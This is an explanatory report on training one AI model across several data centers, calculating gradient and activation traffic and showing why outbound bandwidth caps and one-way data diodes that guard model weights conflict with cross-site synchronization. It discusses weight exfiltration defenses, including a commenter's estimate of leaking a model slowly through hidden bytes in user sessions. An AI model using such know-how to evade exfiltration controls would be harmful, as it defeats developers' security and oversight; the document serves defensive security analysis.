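# Training one AI model across several data centers: synchronization traffic and the protection of model weights

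## What does it mean to train one model in several data centers, and what does an outbound cap protect?

Multi-site training means training a single AI model on computers in two or more data centers at once. Throughout the run, the data centers send one another updates to the model so that they all keep working on the same one. An outbound cap protects a valuable model from theft by using hardware at the data center's boundary to limit how fast data can leave. Even an intruder who had taken over the computers inside would need months or years to send the model out. Multi-site training is hard to combine with an outbound cap because it needs a fast outbound link, which the cap deliberately slows.

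### Weights, gradients and the training step

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The computer converts a prompt into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next piece of text. Training produces the weights, and a thief would want them because anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, out of reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the reason for guarding them.

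Training starts from more or less random weights and improves them in small rounds, the training steps. In each step the computers run the model on a batch of text and measure how far its predictions miss the actual text; this error is the loss. They then compute the gradient, which gives for every weight how strongly the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and so the direction and size of the change that the batch suggests. In the simplest version the update is

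new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient),

where the learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. The gradient has one entry for each weight. A model with a trillion weights has a gradient of a trillion numbers, and a new one at every step.

Most large runs use a more elaborate update rule. Adam, a common one, keeps two extra numbers for each weight, a running average of its recent gradients and a running average of their squares, and uses them to steady the size of each change. These extra numbers are called the optimizer state. Developers usually store them at higher precision than the weights, so a full snapshot of a run in progress can be several times as large as the model. A thief who only wants to use the model does not need the optimizer state, but it would help someone who wanted to continue training.

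No single chip could train a large model in a useful time, so developers divide the work among thousands. One way to do this is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model, each spread over many chips, start from identical weights and process different shares of the batch. With two copies, A and B, the chips compute two gradients, average them as (gradient A + gradient B) / 2, and apply the average to both copies. The copies are then identical again, and the next step can begin. Without this exchange, each copy would be updated using only its own share of the data, and the run would produce two different models. The exchange uses an all-reduce, an operation that sums values held by many machines and gives every machine the result.

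Inside one building, the all-reduce runs over short, fast cables. In a multi-site run, the copies sit at different sites, each a facility with its own physical perimeter, and part of the all-reduce has to travel over a long-distance link. Synchronization traffic is everything the sites exchange to train one model: gradients, parameters or, where developers split the model between sites, activations (the intermediate values that one part of the model computes and the next part needs). Everything else that leaves a site, such as model outputs, logs and results, is ordinary egress. Low-communication training methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, let the sites train separately for many steps between exchanges, but the sites must still exchange updates.

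### The weight enclave and the outbound cap

Someone can take model weights out of a data center either on a hard drive or over the network, so if physical security is perfect, only the network remains (Karvonen 2024, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*). A model with trillions of parameters amounts to terabytes of data, far more than the emails or source code that security staff usually have to protect. An outbound cap limits how much data can leave over the network, so the large size of the weights makes them harder to steal.

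*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a cap in detail. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report for protection that could plausibly stop the most capable state intelligence services. The drafters consider an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft of March 2026 from a non-profit task force, and no developer has to follow it. It is written as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls and the source of labels such as SC-7(10).

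The architecture has two layers. The outer layer is a network for research and development, with no connection to the internet. This network contains one or more weight enclaves, isolated segments that hold the protected weights and the systems that need direct access to them for training, running the model or studying its internals. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility and may run only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed.

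Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", sets the outbound cap. It calls for hardware that limits the rate of outbound flows from the enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed the attempt. Hardware matters here because an intruder with full control of the servers could switch off a limit that the servers enforce, but could not make a slow physical line faster. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the control, also want monitoring, traffic analysis and searches for hidden messages, with the cap as a backstop if all of these fail.

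The time needed to remove one copy of the weights equals their size divided by the permitted outbound rate. The cap must leave room for the enclave's ordinary outbound traffic, so the method only works where that traffic is small compared with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues write that the control assumes protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that where the assumption fails "alternative controls are required". They leave each organization to set the rate according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. To keep the outputs small, they suggest moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, stripping the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or aggregating results before they cross the boundary.

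One-way transfer is stricter than a cap because it uses a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The usual device is a data diode, for example an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return path. A diode pointing inward lets training data and software into an enclave at full speed and lets nothing out. The sender can't even get confirmation that a file arrived, so it has to add redundancy or send the data again. A single-site run could take in most of what it needs this way and send its few outputs through a narrow capped link. A run split across sites needs traffic in both directions, because an all-reduce requires each participant's values to reach all the others.

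### Where the idea comes from

Greenblatt (2024) argued for upload limits in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*, posted on February 6, 2024, on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In the version on his colleagues' blog at Redwood Research, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, he writes that he is not a security expert and that he expects proposals of this sort to be well known.

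His main concern was a facility that runs a finished model for customers, which is harder to cap because the answers have to leave. He reasoned that the amount of text a developer's best model generates would probably not be wildly different from the model's own size, because if people used it vastly more than that, spending more to train a better one would have been worthwhile. Much of the other data need not leave, since prompts come from outside and rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning can stay on the servers. He proposed compressing the answers with a weaker model whose theft would matter little. Copies of the weaker model on both sides of the boundary predict the strong model's text, so only the corrections have to cross.

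Greenblatt applied the numbers to a then hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of compressed weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. He admitted that the rate of 0.1 bits was the weak point of the estimate. His colleague Fabien Roger had compressed answers to below 1 bit per token in an experiment with small open models, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights, and the advantage would be gone.

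*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, describes the same floor from the operator's side. If the only wire out of a machine can carry 100 GB a day, an attacker with full control of the machine can take at most that much each day. But the operator cannot set the limit below what customers must receive, and any limit high enough to serve them also allows a slow leak. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that hiding 128 bytes in each of a billion user sessions a month would leak a 0.64 TB model in about half a year.

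Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits would be a relatively cheap way to force attackers to defeat a data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defense. Even where the limit holds, he wrote, an intruder could use the model on the developer's own machines or compress the weights before sending them. He suggested training in a separate data center with even tighter upload limits than the one that serves customers. Staff would physically carry the finished weights from there to where they are used. Such a facility serves no customers, so it has little to send out as long as the whole training run takes place inside it.

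### Which developers report such controls

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company described these controls as more experimental than most of the other new measures, which it called established practice. Its reasoning matches Greenblatt's, that the weights are so large that a low limit on outbound traffic makes them slow to steal. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that an attacker could hardly finish before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. It gave no rate. It also placed nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, so the announcement describes a weaker defense than the one Thiergart and colleagues want. The company benefited immediately,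 because the work forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

The control was still in place in the summer of 2026. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company lists egress bandwidth limits among ten measures that protect its weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have one. According to the review, Anthropic also concedes that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet withstand the most sophisticated state attackers.

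Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks, and that bandwidth limits were a step in that direction. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had prototype environments for testing how much isolation would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

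OpenAI's precautions for its more capable models include isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of model weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Restricting network access determines which connections exist, while a bandwidth cap limits how much data can pass through those that remain, and a company can adopt either measure without the other.

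### A running example

To make the sizes easier to compare, this section uses illustrative values that don't describe an actual run. The cap is an assumption, because neither Anthropic nor the SL5 drafters give a rate.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion |
| Storage per weight | 2 bytes (16 bits) |
| One copy of the model | 2 TB |
| Sites | 2, each with a full copy |
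| Training pace | one step every 10 seconds |
| Outbound cap at each site | one copy per year: about 5.5 GB a day, or 0.5 Mbit/s |

Sending the weights out under the cap would take a year at 16 bits per weight. Developers often shrink finished models to 4 bits per weight to run them more cheaply, with some loss of quality. A thief who did the same would have only 500 GB to send and could finish in three months. The cap suits a training site much better than a site with many customers. Logs, test scores and progress reports from a training run can fit within 5.5 GB a day if the staff choose carefully what to send. For customer traffic, Greenblatt cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated around 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes a word, that is 600 GB of uncompressed text, more than a hundred times the example's daily allowance.

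The gradient is too large to fit under the cap. With one 2-byte number for each of the trillion weights, it occupies 2 TB, as much as the model. If the two sites use ordinary data parallelism without compression, each has to send the other that amount at every step. Outbound volume can be measured in model-copy equivalents, where one equivalent is the size of one 16-bit copy of the weights. Each site sends one every 10 seconds, while the cap allows one a year, so the training link would have to carry about three million times as much as the cap permits. The assumption behind SC-7(10), that the model is much larger than what has to leave, therefore does not hold for synchronization traffic. A gradient is not a copy of the weights, but the cap limits bytes whatever they contain, and a link that can carry 2 TB of gradients in 10 seconds can carry 2 TB of weights in the same time.

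## Which large training runs span several sites, and how are the sites connected?

Google and Meta have trained large models across several data center buildings, and Microsoft has built a network for training one model at sites in different states. The developers disclose much less about how far apart the sites are, and the runs they describe in most detail took place in nearby buildings. The clearest long-distance cases are two experiments: NVIDIA trained a model at two sites about 1,000 km apart, and Google researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using a method that reduces communication between sites.

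### Why developers spread a run

The main reason to spread training across several sites is electricity. If trends continue, training clusters could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the largest US power plant, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI. Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. Several smaller sites can use existing spare capacity, for example beside gas plants that run only when demand peaks.

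Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building a second training site so far from the first. Google's Koley and Singh (2026) write in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that electricity is far harder to move than data, so Google builds where it can find power and connects the campuses by fiber. The industry analysts Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that construction times and permits also limit how fast a single site can grow.

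### Campus, region and continent

"Several data centers" can mean neighboring buildings or sites a thousand kilometers apart. For protecting the weights, these cases differ in who controls the land between the data centers.

Buildings on one campus can share a fence and guards, and the cables between them can stay on the operator's land. An operator could treat such a campus as one site and apply the outbound cap to the lines that leave it. Campuses in one region may be tens of kilometers apart, each with its own perimeter, so the fiber between them usually crosses land the operator doesn't control. Fiber between sites across a continent runs for hundreds or thousands of kilometers, typically underground along major highways, with amplifiers on the route. At both of these scales, regional and continental, synchronization traffic has to leave one guarded perimeter and enter another.

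Longer links also tend to have less capacity. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes this with an oversubscription ratio, which compares a link's capacity with the traffic that the machines behind it could send. At 1:8, the link can carry an eighth of that traffic. The study gives ratios of about 1:3 to 1:8 between buildings in one region, up to roughly 100 km apart, and worse than 1:8 between regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

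### Runs across buildings and nearby campuses

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, says that the company trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on chips in several data centers. Google split each copy of the model over a large group of chips and used data parallelism between the groups, which exchanged gradients synchronously at every step. It found its network fast enough for this. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used multiple sites and several clusters within them, but that the company does not disclose the number of locations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach for a later generation, which Google trained synchronously on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers.

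*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that the distances between the sites used to train Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are not public. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI estimated from the likely amount of computation that Google needed 2 to 20 of the chip groups, drawing 20 to 200 MW in total. It suspects that they were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

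In 2024, Patel and colleagues mapped sites that Google could connect across a wider area. They counted three sites about 15 miles from each other around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. They expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Their map gives a plausible regional layout but does not show which sites trained which model.

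Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. They do not report a run of that size. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) explain in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that very large runs use Google's Jupiter network to reach other sites. Jupiter also connects the chips to storage and general-purpose computers. Gradients therefore share the network with many other kinds of data, which makes an outbound cap awkward to apply.

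Meta has published more about how its multi-building runs work. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs (the chips most used for AI) in one building. Li and colleagues report that since Llama 4 it has run training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of nearby buildings with an oversubscription ratio of 1:2.8. Data takes 30 times as long to travel between GPUs in different buildings as between GPUs in the same rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, and the copies exchange gradients across buildings at every step. A normal step takes about 20 seconds, so the running example's 10 seconds is realistic.

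Li and colleagues describe a setup in which GPUs in different buildings each hold only part of the weights and fetch the rest when they need them, so both weights and gradients cross between buildings. This traffic made up 11.3% of the total, and the jobs ran with high GPU utilization.

Meta lost the most training time to hardware failures. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole run took up to 10 minutes. Only 44% of the time went to useful training. That share rose to 80% when they let the unaffected copies of the model keep training while the failed one recovered. A cluster with as many chips in a single building would have much the same problem.

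### Runs over hundreds of kilometers

Meta expects future models to need millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 km apart, so it is preparing for greater distances. To study training over these distances, Li and colleagues built a test bed from separate GPU clusters, with spools of up to 500 km of fiber to reproduce the delay. They reduced the capacity by taking links out of service, and with 44 of the 48 links between two clusters out, the ratio was 1:16.

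The best way to divide the work depended on the model's design. For a 17-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, data parallelism between the sites was 28% faster at 1:16 than placing different layers at different sites and sending activations between them. For a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights at a time, splitting the layers was 49% faster than data parallelism when the model had 128 experts (interchangeable blocks of weights). These experiments used at most 128 GPUs, and Li and colleagues simulated larger clusters. To avoid complicating the work of Meta's model developers, they considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, which excludes low-communication training.

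In a test, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back. The two-site run reached over 96% of the single-site speed. Each site added up its own gradients so that only the sums had to cross the link, and the software sent them in pieces while the GPUs were still computing.

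The test shows that synchronous training can tolerate a delay of this length. NVIDIA did not publish the link's capacity, so the test does not show how much capacity is needed. NVIDIA also sells the equipment, and the test used about 3% as many GPUs as Meta's multi-building runs.

Microsoft has made the largest publicly announced attempt to train over such distances. In late 2025 it connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to the news site GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network between the sites and over 120,000 miles of fiber added across the United States in a year. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud business, said at the company's 2025 Build conference that the network supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth. He gave this as a total for the network,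 so the capacity between Wisconsin and Atlanta could be different.

Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described the Fairwater sites as a network "supporting that one job" of training a model, but Microsoft did not name a model it had trained this way. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud platform, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", which he attributed to no one else having reached Microsoft's scale.

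"One job" may also include work that needs no exchange of gradients. Microsoft lists reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data among the tasks it can assign to different sites. A second site could generate practice answers for reinforcement learning and send back text, but it would still need new copies of the weights as the model improved.

OpenAI uses Microsoft's Fairwater sites but has disclosed little about training runs that span them. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a company video that no single cluster had enough computing power for GPT-4.5. "We had to go to multicluster training", he said, according to a transcript in the technical notes *GPT 4.5*. The clusters may have been on the same campus, so this does not show that the run spanned several sites. OpenAI has since reported using one network protocol, MRC, both at its site in Abilene,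 Texas, and in the Fairwater supercomputers, but this does not show that a single training run used both. Epoch AI estimates that the Fairwater site in Atlanta has 636 MW of power for computing equipment and considers it likely that OpenAI trains there.

Outsiders do not know whether any current frontier model synchronizes at every step between distant sites. Patel and colleagues, who are outside analysts, wrote in 2024 that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all used synchronous training, and they expected developers to synchronize less often as runs grew. They also listed Anthropic, which limits its outbound bandwidth, among the companies already expanding from one campus to several.

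### Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run

Epoch AI calculated whether data centers spread over thousands of kilometers could synchronize at every step of a very large training run. Its hypothetical design places a data center beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters for about 100 days, using about 100 times as much computation as the training of Grok 4, the largest run at the time of the study.

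The required link speed depends on how long a training step takes. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. Epoch AI put this limit at 1.1 billion tokens for its run, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. It allowed the exchange between sites to take at most 5% of each step, or about a quarter of a second. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, the run would take only five days longer.

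A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring. That leaves most of the quarter second for sending the gradient, which is 144 TB at 16 bits per number. Sending it in that time requires 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in each direction between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The table applies the same 5% rule to the running example, ignoring the small signal delay.

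| Quantity | Epoch AI's design | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 23 | 2 |
| Weights | 72 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Gradient at 16 bits | 144 TB | 2 TB |
| Length of a step | 4.8 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time allowed for the exchange | about 0.25 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Link speed in each direction | 6,000 Tbit/s | 32 Tbit/s |
| Fiber pairs needed | about 120 | 1 |

One pair of fibers would be enough for the example, because Epoch AI assumes standard equipment that sends 51.2 Tbit/s over each pair. The link would run more than 60 million times as fast as the outbound cap allows.

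The network in Epoch AI's design would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding chips. The estimate doesn't include the cost of encrypting the links or protecting the route. Epoch AI concluded that such a run is technically feasible and that utilities that won't supply multi-gigawatt sites are unlikely to stop the growth of AI training.

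NVIDIA's test supports the calculation's estimate of delay, since its 21 milliseconds are close to the ring's 24. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the required bandwidth at this scale. Epoch AI also assumes very reliable fiber, with about one resent packet per exchange. Li and colleagues found that packet loss was more than 20 times as high between Meta's regions as within a building. Frequent losses would lengthen the exchange, although a dedicated network could be more reliable than the ones Meta measured. However, Epoch AI deliberately chose a hard case. In practice, much of the computation in such a run would go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to distribute.

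### Reasons to stay on one campus

Despite this result, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power. Long links can fail, and they complicate scheduling and saving a run's progress. A network across several states needs permits in each one. A single campus also gives developers more freedom in how they train, because a future method that needs much more communication might not work between distant sites. Epoch AI's example of a campus built to grow is a 1.8 GW data center in Wyoming, which its developer, Crusoe, claims can expand to 10 GW.

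A developer can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. At least three of the seven US sites of Stargate, the data center project for OpenAI, will have their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI. On-site generation becomes harder as sites grow, because gigawatts of gas power need a large pipeline. When it wrote the 10 GW study, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power. It expected developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to use networks of sites for clusters above 10 GW.

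Epoch AI's comparison covers cost, power and engineering but not the theft of weights. A strict cap on outbound data would be another reason to train on one campus.

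## What crosses the link at each training step, and could any of it run one way?

In ordinary data parallelism, the two sites exchange gradients at every step. In the running example, each site sends the other 2 TB every 10 seconds. If the sites divide the work differently, they may exchange weights or activations instead, and the volume changes, but traffic still has to flow both ways. A strictly one-way link works only if one site stops contributing to the other's model, or if the sites train separately and combine their models at the end.

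### One step between two sites

At each step, sites A and B each take half of the batch. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divides the work into four phases. In the forward pass, the chips run text through the model's layers and predict each next token. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and compute the gradient. The third phase is adding up the gradients. A batch typically contains one to ten million tokens, too many to process at once, so the chips process it in smaller portions called mini-batches and add each portion's gradient to a running total. In the fourth phase, the chips update the weights.

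The sites have to exchange and average their gradients before the update. Both then apply the same average with the same optimizer state, so their weights stay identical even though no weights cross the link.

### How much an all-reduce sends

The usual way to carry out a large all-reduce is to arrange the N participants in a ring and cut the gradient into N equal pieces. In the first half of the operation, called reduce-scatter, each participant passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, every participant holds one finished piece of the total. In the second half, called all-gather, the finished pieces travel around the ring for another N − 1 rounds until everyone has all of them. Each participant therefore sends 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N the size of the gradient:

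data sent per participant = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradient.

With two participants, the factor is 1. Site A sends half of its gradient (1 TB), adds the half it receives to the half it kept, and sends back the sum (another 1 TB). The sites could also swap whole gradients, and each would still send 2 TB. As N grows, the factor approaches 2.

Two terabytes every 10 seconds is 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction if the traffic is spread evenly over the whole step. A day has 8,640 such steps, so each site sends data equal in size to 8,640 copies of the model, or about 17 petabytes, every day. The example assumes 2 bytes per gradient value, and adding up gradients at 4 bytes for accuracy would double these traffic figures.

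In practice the link has to be faster than 1.6 Tbit/s, because the gradient isn't available for the whole step. The backward pass computes gradients for the last layers first, and Salpekar and colleagues start sending them while the chips are still working on earlier layers. In an example from *The Life of a Token*, the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass. At that ratio, a 10-second step with a single mini-batch leaves 6.7 seconds for sending, which requires 2.4 Tbit/s. With four mini-batches, the sums are final only during the last backward pass, which leaves 1.7 seconds and requires 9.6 Tbit/s. The 32 Tbit/s in the previous section came from Epoch AI's stricter allowance of half a second. The link carries little data between these bursts.

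### Adding up inside each site first

A large site usually holds more than one copy of the model, and a poorly arranged exchange would send much more data than necessary over the long link. Suppose each site in the example had eight copies. If every copy sent its 2 TB gradient to every other copy, each of the eight at one site would send it to all eight at the other, for a total of 128 TB in each direction. A single ring through all 16 copies would cross the link once in each direction and carry 3.75 TB each way.

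The hierarchical all-reduce that NVIDIA used between Chicago and Ashburn sends less data over the link. First, a reduce-scatter inside each site leaves every GPU with one slice of that site's summed gradient. Each GPU then combines its slice with the matching slice at the other site, and an all-gather inside each site distributes the result. In the example, only one summed gradient of 2 TB leaves each site, however many copies of the model the site holds.

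No schedule can reduce this traffic below 2 TB each way. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (Zhao and Krishnamurthy, 2023) proves that in an all-reduce every piece of data must cross any dividing line between the participants at least once in each direction. Sending less would require compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often, as low-communication training does.

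### Why delay matters as well as volume

A link with enough bandwidth can still slow the run down if data takes too long to arrive. The 21-millisecond round trip in NVIDIA's test would take up only 0.2% of a 10-second step if it occurred once per step. The delay becomes serious when the software divides the exchange into many small operations that have to wait for one another.

Li and colleagues simulated such a case at Meta. They spread data parallelism over groups of 1,024 GPUs, and the software ran 62 group operations at every step. A ring of that size needs 2,046 rounds for an all-reduce, and each round moves only a small piece of the data. When they raised the link's delay to one millisecond, waiting took up most of the communication time and the steps became much longer. A hierarchical exchange helps here too, because fewer rounds cross the long link.

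Delay also limits the speed of each connection. If a pair of GPUs sends 8 MB and waits 21 milliseconds for confirmation before sending more, it can't exceed about 3 Gbit/s, however fast the fiber is. To fill a 1.6 Tbit/s link, the GPUs together must have about 4.2 GB sent but not yet confirmed at any moment. They can do this by sending larger pieces or using many connections at once. Losing a packet can then mean resending a lot of data, because the default protocol for direct transfers between machines' memories resends everything on the connection from the lost packet onward.

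How much delay a run can tolerate depends on how the sites divide the work. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) estimates the tolerable delay at several hundred milliseconds for data parallelism, tens of milliseconds for splitting the model by layers, and tens of microseconds for splitting the calculations inside each layer. It is an expired working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, so its figures are rough guides rather than measured limits.

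### Other ways to divide the work

Data parallelism normally needs a full copy of the model at each place that processes part of the batch. Developers can save memory by sharding the weights, which means storing only a fraction of them on each GPU, as Meta does across its buildings. If the shards are spread over both sites, the weights cross the link. Each site in the example would store half of the weights and send that half (1 TB) to the other site for the calculation. It would then send 1 TB of gradients, so that each half of the summed gradients ends up at the site that stores the matching weights. *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) gives the minimum for a gather or a reduce-scatter as (N − 1)/N times the data per participant, which is half for two sites.

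The total is 2 TB, the same as for an all-reduce, but half of it now consists of model weights. If the software discards the gathered weights after the forward pass and fetches them again for the backward pass, the total rises to 3 TB.

In the hierarchical version of sharding, each site shards a full copy of the model among its own GPUs, and only gradients cross the link. Li and colleagues found this slightly slower than sharding across the link when capacity was moderately constrained, because it uses more memory and so forces smaller mini-batches. But hierarchical sharding was 6.8% faster when the link had a sixteenth of the capacity that the machines could use. On such links, keeping the weights off the long-distance fiber doesn't slow training.

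Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers instead. Site A could hold the first half of the layers and site B the second half. Site A runs text through its layers and sends the resulting activations to B, which finishes the prediction and computes the loss. In the backward pass, B sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, which A needs to adjust its own layers. Each site keeps the gradients of its own weights.

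The volume depends on the amount of text rather than on the number of weights. For each crossing, it is

tokens in the batch × numbers per token × bytes per number.

*The Life of a Token* reports up to 16,384 numbers per token for large models. With a batch of 10 million tokens and 2 bytes per number, about 0.33 TB crosses the link in each direction, a sixth of the volume of the gradients. Pipeline and data parallelism would send equal amounts at about 60 million tokens per batch. At the 1.1 billion tokens per batch that Epoch AI assumed for its much larger model, the pipeline would send 18 times as much as data parallelism in the example.

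This estimate assumes that each token crosses the boundary once in the forward pass. To keep the chips busy, developers often give each site several separate groups of layers, so the activations go back and forth between sites. Meta's usual schedule would cause hundreds of crossings per step. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found data parallelism faster for a model that uses all its weights on every token. Data parallelism lost its advantage when they cut the batch from 176 sequences to 88, and the pipeline was faster with still smaller batches. In mixture-of-experts models, adding experts increases the number of weights and therefore the size of the gradient, but the activations stay the same size, which favors the pipeline.

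Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer between machines. It typically needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers would need 400 for every mini-batch. Between sites 1,000 km apart, each would take at least 10.5 milliseconds of travel time, or more than four seconds of waiting per mini-batch. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a small group of closely connected machines.

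Another arrangement uses a central parameter server, a set of machines that keeps the official version of the model, receives updates from the sites, and returns the new parameters. If the server were at site A in the example and updated the model at every step, site B would send 2 TB of gradients and receive 2 TB of weights per step. If the server were at a third location, it would exchange that amount with each site, and one more place would hold the model.

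*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind in production. It trained a model with 100 billion parameters on up to nine clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, and the extra work took up less than 6% of the training time. Each cluster sends its whole local model, not just a gradient, and receives the updated global model. One exchange is about 400 GB, or 4 bytes per parameter. That takes more than five minutes at 10 Gbit/s, the speed of the faster links in one of the paper's tests, so the clusters train for many steps between exchanges.

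They chose a central server because it can exchange data with each cluster at that cluster's own speed, while an all-reduce runs at the speed of its slowest link. Traffic still runs in both directions, as it does in all five arrangements in the table.

| Division of the work | What crosses between A and B | Volume each way per step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, full copy at each site | gradients in both directions | 2 TB |
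| Data parallelism, weights sharded over both sites | weights and gradients in both directions | 2 to 3 TB |
| Pipeline, one boundary | activations from A, their gradients from B | about 0.33 TB |
| Tensor parallelism, 100 layers | partial results of every layer in both directions | about 130 TB |
| Parameter server at A | gradients from B, weights from A | 2 TB |

The pipeline and tensor rows assume 10 million tokens per batch and 16,384 numbers per token. Even the smallest figure, 0.33 TB, is about 60 times the 5.5 GB that the example's cap allows per day, and the pipeline would send that much every 10 seconds.

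### Why a one-way link has no permitted direction

A data diode is useful where one side of a link may send and the other may only receive. *Private Sector Cyber Resilience and the Role of Data Diodes*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, distinguishes two main uses. To protect a secret, an operator lets data into the network that holds it but lets nothing out. To protect an asset such as a nuclear plant, an operator can let readings out while blocking incoming commands.

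In either case the two sides have different roles. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) likewise describes cross-domain systems, the broader class of equipment for controlled connections, as a way to link networks of different sensitivity, trust or classification. Two training sites, by contrast, hold the same model and so have the same secret to protect. A diode that points into site A protects A's weights but leaves site B with an unrestricted outbound link, and reversing the diode leaves A with that link instead.

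Zhao and Krishnamurthy's proof shows that any arrangement of the all-reduce must send data in both directions. Each of the gradient's trillion entries has one value at A and another at B. If A computes their sum, B must send its value to A, and A must send the sum back. If B computes it, the same happens in reverse. If both compute it, each must send its value to the other. A third site that did the adding would not help, because A and B would each have to send their values there. Nor would a single fiber that alternates between directions, since each site would still send 2 TB per step.

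The other ways of dividing the work also fail over a one-way link. With sharded weights, a site that can't receive data lacks half of the model and can't run it. In a pipeline without a return path, site A sends activations to site B but receives nothing back about how its own layers contributed to the error, so only B's layers can improve. That could be enough to adapt a model whose early layers are already good, but not to train one from random weights.

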